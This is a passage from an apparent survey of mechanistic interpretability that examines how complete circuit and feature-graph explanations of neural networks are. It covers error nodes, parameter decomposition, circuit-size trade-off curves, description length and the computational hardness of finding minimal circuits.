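The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Large truncation errors call for a longer search, while large transcoder errors call for a better transcoder. Mazur and colleagues recommend reporting them separately, but their own summary combines them:

| Source of the target's activation | Image features | Text features |
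|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes of both kinds | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Inputs to the model | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Contributions below the threshold for inclusion | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

They conclude that a graph for an image feature accounts for roughly half of what it is meant to explain. Even this could be an overestimate, because the percentages add positive and negative contributions, so large errors with opposite signs would cancel. A longer search would probably not help much. When they compared searches of 500 and 1,500 steps, the longer search doubled the size of the pruned graphs, but the correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of real ablations rose only from 0.658 to 0.691.

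### What is in the errors?

There is good evidence that the errors contain more than random noise, so a large error node may hide computation. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the network's performance, much more than removing those for MLPs and attention.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages of text, so adding features may leave much of the difficult part unexplained.

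Linear prediction separates the error into two parts that may have different causes, but it doesn't make the error understandable, because a large matrix of weights is no easier to read than the activations. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part they couldn't predict may be fundamentally different from the rest. They tried to shrink it by choosing the active features more carefully, which helped very slightly. Adding a linear transformation of the features from earlier layers helped more. Perhaps some of what an autoencoder misses at one layer is information that an earlier autoencoder had already captured.

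These experiments used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations at a single point, so the figures may not hold for transcoders. If transcoder errors are similar, though, treating them as fixed is a problem. The graph has no edges into error nodes, so its predictions hold errors constant when an earlier feature changes. But an error that can be half predicted from the activations will usually change with them.

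### Omissions that leave no error

Both scores measure influence only among the graph's nodes and error terms, so some omissions don't lower them. For example, the graphs don't explain why attention heads look where they do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph for the next word, "Sally", shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that an attention head looked there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt".

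Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. These gaps don't appear in the error nodes, because the method takes the attention patterns as given instead of trying to reproduce them. They say many of their graphs were "essentially useless" for this reason.

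Feature graphs also leave out inactive features. An edge's weight includes the activation of its source, so a feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing influence, even if its inactivity is the reason for the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this works only if we already suspect which comparison will reveal them. Once we have identified an inactive feature, Mazur and colleagues' method can explain it, because the method breaks down the feature's value before the threshold, which exists whether or not the feature is active.

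The most serious omission is a check that the features compute the output in the same way as the network. Ameisen and colleagues compare the rebuilt network to a simple approximation of a curve, which matches the curve at one point but can diverge from it on either side. When they ablated features in the 18-layer model on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. This is encouraging, but a rank correlation gives little evidence about whether the sizes are right.

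A harder test was to make the same change in the original and the rebuilt network and compare their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences then grew from layer to layer. With transcoders that had more features, the responses matched slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Adding features can therefore improve the completeness score while making the explanation less faithful.

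The higher scores of cross-layer transcoders in the table come with a similar drawback. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read and gets a better replacement score, but if the network strengthens the signal one layer at a time, that version describes a mechanism the network doesn't use.

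Mazur and colleagues' results also suggest that a more complete graph can be less faithful. Their graphs accounted for much more of the activation of text features than of image features, but the average rank correlation with real ablations was lower for text (0.55) than for images (0.68). The difference nearly disappeared with ordinary correlations, which depend more on the largest effects.

### Splitting the weights instead

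Parameter decomposition avoids reconstruction errors by dividing up the network's parameters instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. If θ stands for all the parameters in the network, the method looks for components that satisfy

$$\theta=\theta_1+\theta_2+\cdots+\theta_m$$

where each component is simple and as few as possible are needed for any one input. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the weights

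$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) needs only the component with the 3, and the input (0, 1) needs only the component with the 2. As with additive completeness, an exact sum is not enough to identify the right components. Two copies of the original matrix with every number halved would also sum to the original, but every input would need both copies.

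This approach has an advantage over transcoders because it doesn't need to freeze attention. Attention heads have parameters too, so the components can include the weights that determine which positions a head attends to.

The main difficulty is how many numbers the components take to store. In the first version, each component could be as large as the network, so splitting GPT-2 small into 1,000 components would take 124 billion numbers. If the number of components grew in proportion to the network's size, the total would grow with the square of that size. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used smaller components, each the product of one column and one row. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, such a component takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It also trained a function to estimate which components are needed for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then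 extended this method to small transformers.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) report the most substantial result so far in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They decomposed a small language model, including its attention layers, and built graphs for some prompts with weight components as nodes. They could interpret parts of these graphs.

To decide which components a prompt needs, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses adversarial ablation, which looks for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unnecessary ones. It reports that this method was important for finding the right nodes, and argues that this casts doubt on subnetworks found without it. Random removals had similarly missed the large gaps in the Mary-and-John circuit.

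The components always add up to the whole network, but a graph for one prompt can still be incomplete. It includes only the components that seem necessary for that prompt, and a weak test might miss one that matters. A component can also be necessary even if no one can say what it does.

The method also hasn't been scaled to large models. Vigouroux and Sharkey say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that doing so takes vast computing power. They instead decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs, and assign everything else to a single catch-all component. They used this approach to extract a part of a four-block transformer that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The components still add up exactly to the original network, but only because the catch-all component, like an error node, holds whatever the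 analysis didn't try to explain.

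## How much larger does an explanation get as it becomes more complete?

Moving parts from a catch-all component into the explanation makes it more complete but also longer. Gilpin and colleagues wanted researchers to judge methods across the whole trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. For circuits, researchers can measure this trade-off by plotting the number of components against a score for faithfulness or completeness.

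### Drawing the curve

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, drew curves for the Mary-and-John task in two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained on a further billion tokens. The standard model was trained only to predict the next token. The robust model had adversarial training, in which a search procedure makes small, harmful changes to the word vectors and the model learns to predict well despite them. After training, both models preferred the right name more than 99% of the time.

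Making a curve takes four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of each of the 32,491 connections, here with integrated gradients.
2. Sort the connections by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign.
3. Keep the top k connections at their normal values, and give all the others the values they have when the two names are swapped.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference the circuit recovers, on a scale where 0 is the fully swapped run and 1 is the intact network.

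Elimadi repeated steps 3 and 4 for 16 sizes, nine of which appear here.

| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the standard model, 1,000 connections (about 3% of the graph) recover 87% of the preference for the right name. Reaching 98% takes another 15,000. The smallest circuits do worse than no circuit, probably because the ranking ignores the sign of each connection's effect and so adds some with negative effects early.

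The curve also depends on the search method. When Elimadi required the chosen connections to join up, the area under the curve rose by 0.81, a large increase given that the standard model's area had been 0.87. A better search might find much smaller circuits in either model.

### What a single threshold hides

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the size at which the circuit first reaches some target. At a 90% target, the robust model's circuit needs 1,000 connections and the standard model's needs 4,000. At 95%, they need 2,000 and 16,000. But at 70%, the robust model's circuit needs more connections than the standard model's, 1,000 compared with 512.

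The comparison is so sensitive to the target because the standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 connections. Nobody has a principled reason to choose a 91% target over an 87% one, but the two models tie at 87%, while at 91% the standard model needs eight times as many connections, based on the rounded figures.

The robust model's curve also has a dip. Its faithfulness reaches 0.97 at 2,000 connections, falls to 0.92 at 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. If we required faithfulness to stay above 95% as more connections are added, the robust model would need 8,000 connections instead of 2,000, and its advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two. Dips are worse for single inputs, where *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes faithfulness as highly non-monotonic. That paper recommends a pessimistic version of the score that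 can't get worse as connections are added.

Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a target, but the result depends on the scale of the axis. Elimadi's areas are 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, on a logarithmic axis where going from 1 connection to 2 counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. On a linear axis, the same measurements give about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, which reverses the ranking.

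Edin and colleagues object that averaging over explanation sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do, penalizes methods that correctly find strong negative components. Such a method includes these components early, which lowers faithfulness at small sizes and increases the method's average distance from the network. The objection is fair, because a complete explanation needs those components.

Even so, the robust model's advantage at high targets seems real for this task. All four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed at most 2,000 connections to reach either 90% or 95%. In a pair trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the other model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The cause of the advantage is less clear. The robust model also had 26% fewer learned features active on the task, but at 85% both circuits had 1,000 connections, so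 fewer features don't reliably mean a smaller circuit.

In practice, people often choose the threshold by looking at the curve. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a program first kept the circuits that no other circuit beat on both size and closeness to the network. It then discarded those that kept less than 80% of the network's accuracy or whose probabilities differed too much from the network's, and a person chose from the rest. One of the chosen circuits contained 32.9% of its model's connections. This procedure is sensible, but the resulting size depends partly on that person's preferences.

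The score on the vertical axis can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructed pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the higher standard faithfulness score reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. The score is measured by running a circuit while values outside it are replaced, and some circuits happen to work better under those conditions. A rising curve may therefore partly show that the circuit is getting better at working with replaced values.

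### When the circuit does better than the network

Some circuits exceed the full network's score as they grow. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on prompts with twelve labelled sentences and a thirteenth to label. The labels were either symbols such as "foo" and "bar" or rare words such as "zorp" and "quil". The paper measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label.

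The circuit includes heads that look up the right label, heads that copy it to the output, and "brakes" that push against the most recent label. The table gives the margin when every head outside the circuit takes its value from another prompt.

| Heads kept | Margin with symbols | Margin with rare words |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| All 1,152 (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |

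According to the paper, 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words, or 60% and 77% when the other heads are replaced with averages. With 189 heads, the margin is more than twice the intact model's.

This is a success if the aim is to find heads that can do the task, but the larger circuit describes Qwen less accurately than the smaller one. With symbols, the 79-head circuit's margin differs from the intact model's by 0.28, and the 189-head circuit's differs by 0.89. With rare words, the differences are 0.47 and 1.26. The 189-head circuit favours the right symbol by odds of about 4.2 to 1, while the intact model favours it by about 1.7 to 1.

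The difference comes from the heads that the circuit leaves out, which mostly lower the margin. Removing only the leftover heads in layers 20–27 raises the margin by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare words, and removing those in layers 28–35 raises it by 0.35 and 0.65. The paper still calls the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, apparently because nothing helpful is missing there. But the criterion of Wang and colleagues, which the paper sets out to follow, counts a gap in either direction, and the heads that lower the margin are part of the reason it is 0.55 rather than 1.44.

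How the researchers chose the heads probably contributed to the overshoot. They added 110 heads to the first 79, and found 73 of those 110 by searching for heads whose removal lowers the margin when the labels are ordinary words. The test replaces heads only at the final position, so it leaves intact the earlier steps that attach a class to each label. An account of the whole computation would need more than 189 heads.

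The paper also explains why the account has to be long. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, whatever the search method. When the right answer flips from one label to the other, 14 heads account for half of the direct change, and 46 account for 80%. The effects are spread even more widely in the first 20 layers. Of the 640 heads there, 636 change the margin by less than 0.02 when removed alone, but removing all those outside the 79-head circuit lowers it by 0.16 for symbols and 0.29 for rare words, a combined effect of hundreds of heads that a short list would miss.

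### Neurons, features and connections

The size of a complete explanation depends on what counts as one component. So far, the horizontal axis has shown the number of connections for one model and the number of attention heads for another, so the two sizes aren't comparable.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored components on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types. For each kind of component, they added the highest-scoring ones to the circuit first and replaced the rest with their averages. They plotted separate curves for faithfulness and the complement score.

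Circuits made of neuron activations were much smaller than those made of entries in the MLP's output, partly because each active neuron adds a vector to the output, which has 4,096 entries in this model. The same contribution can therefore count as one component or as thousands, depending on the unit used.

Learned features could in principle make circuits even smaller, because one feature can stand for a pattern spread across many neurons. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of features from sparse autoencoders were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. With RelP, the two were about the same size. The RelP circuits had about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, in a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The results were similar in two sizes of Gemma-2.

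The neurons also have an advantage that the count doesn't show, which is that they are parts of the original model, so nothing is lost in a reconstruction, whereas the feature circuits could include error nodes. But the ablation changes only one kind of component at a time. The attention heads keep running, so the 200 neurons don't have to account for how information about the subject reaches the verb.

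A list of neurons also doesn't show how they work together. When Arora and colleagues added the connections between neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. An explanation of the same behaviour therefore needs either 200 components or about 100,000, depending on whether it has to include the connections.

Researchers sometimes convert one kind of component into another so that they can compare the sizes of different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a rule that counts a node as all its outgoing connections, and one of the d entries in a node's output as 1/d of those connections. The rule is a convention, and it doesn't measure how much there is to learn about each component.

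### Counting bits instead of components

Description length, the number of bits needed to send an explanation to someone else, is a more general measure of size. It applies to neurons, features and connections because all of them can be described in bits.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. Suppose that we want to send a friend the activations of one layer of GPT-2 small, token by token. We can send the list of active features and how strongly each is active, which takes at most about

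$$k\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits per token}$$

where k is the number of active features, B the bits for each activation and D the number of features to choose from. The logarithm is the cost of saying which feature is meant. An autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. Their formula gives 2,006, which is still more than 1,405.) This useless dictionary would score best by number of active features but poorly by description length.

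One test on handwritten digits compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. Those with very few active features learned something close to whole digits, and those with many learned dots and fragments. The shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

The GPT-2 figures exclude the dictionary and the autoencoder's errors. The dictionary has 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. It adds almost nothing per token if it is sent once and used for billions of tokens, but for someone who wants to understand a single sentence, it would be by far the largest part of the message. Ayonrinde and colleagues also acknowledge that the autoencoder captures 93% of the variance, while the two alternatives lose nothing.

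Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the cost of errors explicitly:

$$L(\text{behaviour})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation})$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors. With this term included, a short explanation with many errors can have a similar total to a long one with few.

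### Which components pay for themselves?

As an invented example, suppose we want to explain which name GPT-2 small prefers in each of 1,024 sentences. Naming one of its 32,491 connections takes about 15 bits, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. Correcting a wrong prediction takes 10 bits, because we only need to identify the sentence and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. We start with an explanation that includes ten connections and predicts the wrong name for 40 sentences. Adding connection A would fix 12 of these errors, and adding connection B would fix one.

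| Explanation | Bits for connections | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten connections | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Ten connections and A | 165 | 280 | 445 |
| Ten connections, A and B | 180 | 270 | 450 |

Describing A takes 15 bits and saves 120, so the shortest description includes it. It leaves out B, which also takes 15 bits but saves only 10. The number of bits needed to encode an error determines this cutoff, so nobody has to choose a target such as 90%.

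The cutoff still depends on what we are trying to describe. With 10,240 sentences, B might fix ten errors, saving about 13 bits for each, and would then be worth including. A backup component fixes no errors on the intact network, so adding sentences never makes it worth including. That could change only if we also want to describe runs in which other parts have been removed. Gauderis and colleagues' measure of error can cover natural inputs alone or interventions as well.

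The same reasoning applies to splitting features. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. Adding a third feature for when both are active always lowers the average number of active features. But if the two are independent, it slightly raises the description length under Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If they are nearly always active together, with each appearing alone on only 1% of tokens, the third feature lowers the length from 0.938 to 0.598 and is worth having.

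Adding up the bits has a serious weakness for anyone worried about rare failures, because a wrong prediction adds 10 bits whether it is harmless or dangerous. A component that matters only in one dangerous case will therefore look like component B. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the errors and find the shortest explanation within that limit. A user can then demand more accuracy where it matters, but has to choose a threshold again.

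An explanation's length in bits also doesn't measure how hard it is for a person to understand. Gauderis and colleagues divide that length into the bits needed to describe the parts and their wiring, and the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. Splitting parts makes each one simpler but adds wiring, as the 100,000 connections in Llama illustrate. The second number depends on the reader's aims and knowledge, and they don't measure it. They hope that networks use regularities people also recognise, in which case compression would tend to make explanations clearer, but they present this as a conjecture.

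*Interpretability in Parameter Space* defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of its behaviour per data point.

### Does anyone have to read the whole thing?

According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), researchers conventionally treat smaller circuits as more interpretable, which is one reason they look for minimal circuits even though finding them can be computationally hard. Zhao argues for short explanations on practical grounds, because a researcher has to be able to inspect an explanation, name its parts and notice when one behaves unexpectedly. Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar point about working memory. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could understand the features if each one's meaning depended on the others. They therefore require features that people can understand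 one at a time, which makes a long list manageable.

Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose using software to group the neurons and language models to describe them, and have built a pipeline that does this automatically. In a case study that used some of these tools, their method found 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. With the help of automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected from their labels.

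There is some evidence that software can do the grouping too. For the Dallas prompt, the features that Birardi and Paulo's program grouped redirected the model's answer about as often as the ones a person picked. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may not need anyone to have read the full list.

But if software can read an explanation of any length, it could read the full list of parameters, and there seems to be little reason to simplify the network. Simplifying helps only if a person, or a program acting for one, has to judge whether the computation is acceptable. That person will probably read a summary, such as the 23 neurons, which can be incomplete even when the full circuit isn't. Arora and colleagues' faithfulness and complement scores are for whole circuits on the agreement task, so they don't show how much the other 234 neurons contributed to "Austin".

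## Can the smallest complete explanation be found, and can completeness be proved?

Someone who reads that 23 neurons explain "Austin" may wonder whether fewer neurons would explain it as well, and whether the list omits anything important. For a classifier with a few yes-or-no inputs, we can answer both questions exactly by writing the explanation as a logical formula.

### All the reasons for one answer

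*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) explains a classifier's output by its sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is dropped. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or".

For example, suppose a classifier with three inputs outputs 1 when

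$$(X\wedge Z)\vee(Y\wedge\neg Z)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Z works as a switch. When Z is on, the classifier copies X, and when Z is off, it copies Y. If all three inputs are on, the output is 1.

| Inputs held on | Output as the others vary |
|---|---|
| X and Z | Always 1 |
| X and Y | Always 1 |
| Y and Z | 0 if X is off |
| Any one input | 0 in some cases |

There are therefore two sufficient reasons. The first, X and Z, is easy to see in the formula. The second is X and Y, because when both are on, it doesn't matter which one Z selects. An explanation that gives only the first reason is correct but incomplete, because it suggests that turning Z off might change the output, which stays at 1. The complete reason is X ∧ (Y ∨ Z). It has the same form as A AND (B OR D), the network in which both low-compute circuit tests missed the backup, D.

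The formula describes the classifier perfectly but omits the second reason. Darwiche and Hirth warn that formulas like this, which cover every case without listing every reason, may lead to incomplete explanations.

The complete reason covers only this input's values. If we turn off both X and Z, the output is still 1, because Y is on and Z is off. That reason did not apply to the original input, so that input's complete reason doesn't include it.

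We can also describe the same decision by what would have to change. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a rejected college applicant. One sufficient reason is that the applicant failed the essay and the interview. The other is a failed interview, an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average. The paper derives three necessary reasons from these:

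- The applicant failed the interview.
- The applicant failed the essay or scored below 1450.
- The applicant failed the essay or had a medium grade average.

Each necessary reason is a smallest possible group of facts that contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason. If every fact in such a group changes, none of the sufficient reasons still applies.

A list of all the sufficient reasons can be very long. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that the number of sufficient reasons can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n for n inputs. Suppose a classifier says yes when at least ten of its 20 inputs are on. If all 20 are on, any ten of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 sufficient reasons. But the complete reason is "at least ten inputs are on", so a complete explanation can be short if it uses the right concept.

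### Why the search is hard

Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires searching through sets of inputs and checking whether they guarantee the output. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, and checking a set of 40 means confirming that none of the 2⁶⁰ settings of the other inputs changes the output. Complexity theorists study whether an algorithm could avoid most of this work for every possible network.

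*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) answered this question for one input at a time, and Bassan and colleagues extended the results to sets that determine the output for all inputs. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means a fast algorithm for the problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

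| Task | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one set, for one input | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Find the smallest set, for one input | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| Find the smallest set that works for all inputs | Hard | Fast | Hard |

A linear classifier's answer for one input is easy to explain because each input value moves the score by a known amount. A program can find the smallest complete explanation by fixing the values that most support the answer, one by one, until the others can't overturn it. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest complete explanation is probably hard even for a program that could instantly check whether a given explanation is complete.

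Surprisingly, the last task is easier than the second for decision diagrams and ReLU networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one minimal set of inputs works for all cases, so a program can try removing inputs in any order and always end with the same set. But this set is less informative, because it contains every input that matters in at least one case. It contains X, Y and Z for the three-input classifier, and would probably contain nearly every word of the prompt for a language model.

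We could also settle for a set that usually works. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets that keep the output the same with probability at least δ when the other inputs are random. Their results are for Boolean circuits, which combine inputs with ANDs, ORs and NOTs and are a special case of neural networks. Sampling makes this looser standard quick to check. However many inputs there are, about 220 random settings of the others are enough to distinguish a set that works at least 90% of the time from one that works less than 80%, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right.

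Finding the smallest such set remains hard, and so does getting anywhere near it. With d inputs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, unless all those other hard problems have fast algorithms too. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the factor is about 500, whereas simply listing all 1,000 inputs gives a set at most 1,000 times too large. (The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so 500 is not an exact limit for 1,000 inputs.)

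### The same problem for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove similar results for circuits of neurons in multilayer perceptrons. They ask whether any circuit up to a given size reproduces the network's output when every other neuron is set to zero. Answering this is computationally hard when the circuit must match the output on one input, and harder when it must match on all inputs. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and fast algorithms can't guarantee good approximations. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter for neuron circuits in language models.

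One of their problems, which is close to knockout completeness, is to determine whether the output for a given input stays the same when any k or fewer neurons are removed from a chosen group. This is hard in general, but the running time grows exponentially only with the size of the group. Someone who suspects that ten neurons back each other up needs to test at most 1,024 combinations, which is practical for many networks. Testing them all gives a definite answer about that group, while sampling subsets of a large circuit does not give a definite answer about the circuit.

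All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast and correct for every network, unless standard assumptions about computational hardness are wrong, but they don't show that the smallest circuit in GPT-2 small is hard to find. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve optimization problems that are hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues add that researchers could translate the one-input version of the circuit problem into a logic problem that existing programs often solve well.

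Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because circuit-finding methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent results. This evidence is fairly weak, since the methods could fail for other reasons, such as an unsuitable ablation.

A search can find the smallest circuit without proving that it is the smallest. Suppose a circuit of 20 attention heads in GPT-2 small passes a faithfulness test. The test shows that 20 heads are enough, but proving that 19 are too few means ruling out about 2 × 10²³ circuits of 19 heads, unless some shortcut exists. When researchers call a circuit the smallest, they therefore usually mean the smallest they found.

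### Four strengths of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrates them with a network of six components. The network's output is 1 if an odd number of the components output 1. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1:

- Component 1 outputs x₂.
- Components 2 and 3 both output x₁.
- Components 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- Component 6 always outputs 0.

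The two identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Ablating a component sets its output to 0, and a circuit is faithful only if it matches the network on every input.

| Kind of faithful circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components would break it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component would break it | 1, 2 and 3 |
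| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components would break it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | 1 |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 shows why removing one component at a time isn't enough. Removing only component 2 or only component 3 changes the output to x₁ XOR x₂, and removing only component 1 makes it always 0. A search that tries only single removals therefore stops here and classifies every component as essential. But removing components 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which does the whole task.

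Ordinary addition can also produce removable pairs. Suppose a network computes a − b + c, where each component equals 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Removing a or c alone changes the output to 0, and removing b alone changes it to 1, but removing a and b together leaves it at 0.5. In GPT-2 small, name movers and negative name movers have opposite effects on the output, so trained networks may well contain groups that nearly cancel.

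Weaker guarantees take fewer tests. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a program puts the components in order and uses binary search to find a point where removing the first k leaves the circuit faithful but removing one more makes it unfaithful. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. To find a locally minimal circuit, the program tries removing each connection in repeated passes until no single removal leaves the circuit faithful, which can take up to 528 million tests.

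Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Only one component of a quasi-minimal circuit has to be essential, which would also explain why ACDC's circuits can include superfluous parts.

A single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This condition, called monotonicity, often fails with ordinary ablations. The dip in the curve for Elimadi's robust model is one example.

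### Circuits with a certificate

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also replaces the usual faithfulness test on a limited number of examples with a proof that covers a whole range of cases. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a range. The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A search then removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit stays within the tolerance.

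The certificates cover two kinds of range, one over inputs and one over ablation values. For inputs, every pixel in three images of the same class can vary slightly, while the components outside the circuit are set to zero. For ablation values, the images stay fixed, while the components outside the circuit can take any values they would have on slightly altered versions of those images.

The table compares circuits certified over ranges of inputs with circuits the same search found using only the original images. The third column gives the average circuit size, and the fourth shows how often the circuits found using only the original images stayed within the tolerance over the whole range.

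| Network's task | Components in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

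The certified circuits always hold, by construction, but most ordinary circuits fail after changes too small for a person to notice easily. Certified circuits need only about one to three more components on average. Certifying ablation values took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary searches took less than a second.

A certified circuit could still prefer a different class from the network, because the tolerance applied only to the correct class. It was 2 logits for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. On the digits, the researchers also required the winning class to stay ahead of the runner-up, which is closer to what most users would want. Certified circuits then had 12.0 neurons on average. Ordinary circuits had 5.2, and 73% of them met this requirement.

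The ranges also have to be small. For digits, each pixel could vary by 0.01. Raising this to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, which left out too few neurons to explain much. Similarly, for photographs, the circuits certified for a range of ablation values averaged 65.6 of the 72 filters.

### From certificates back to completeness

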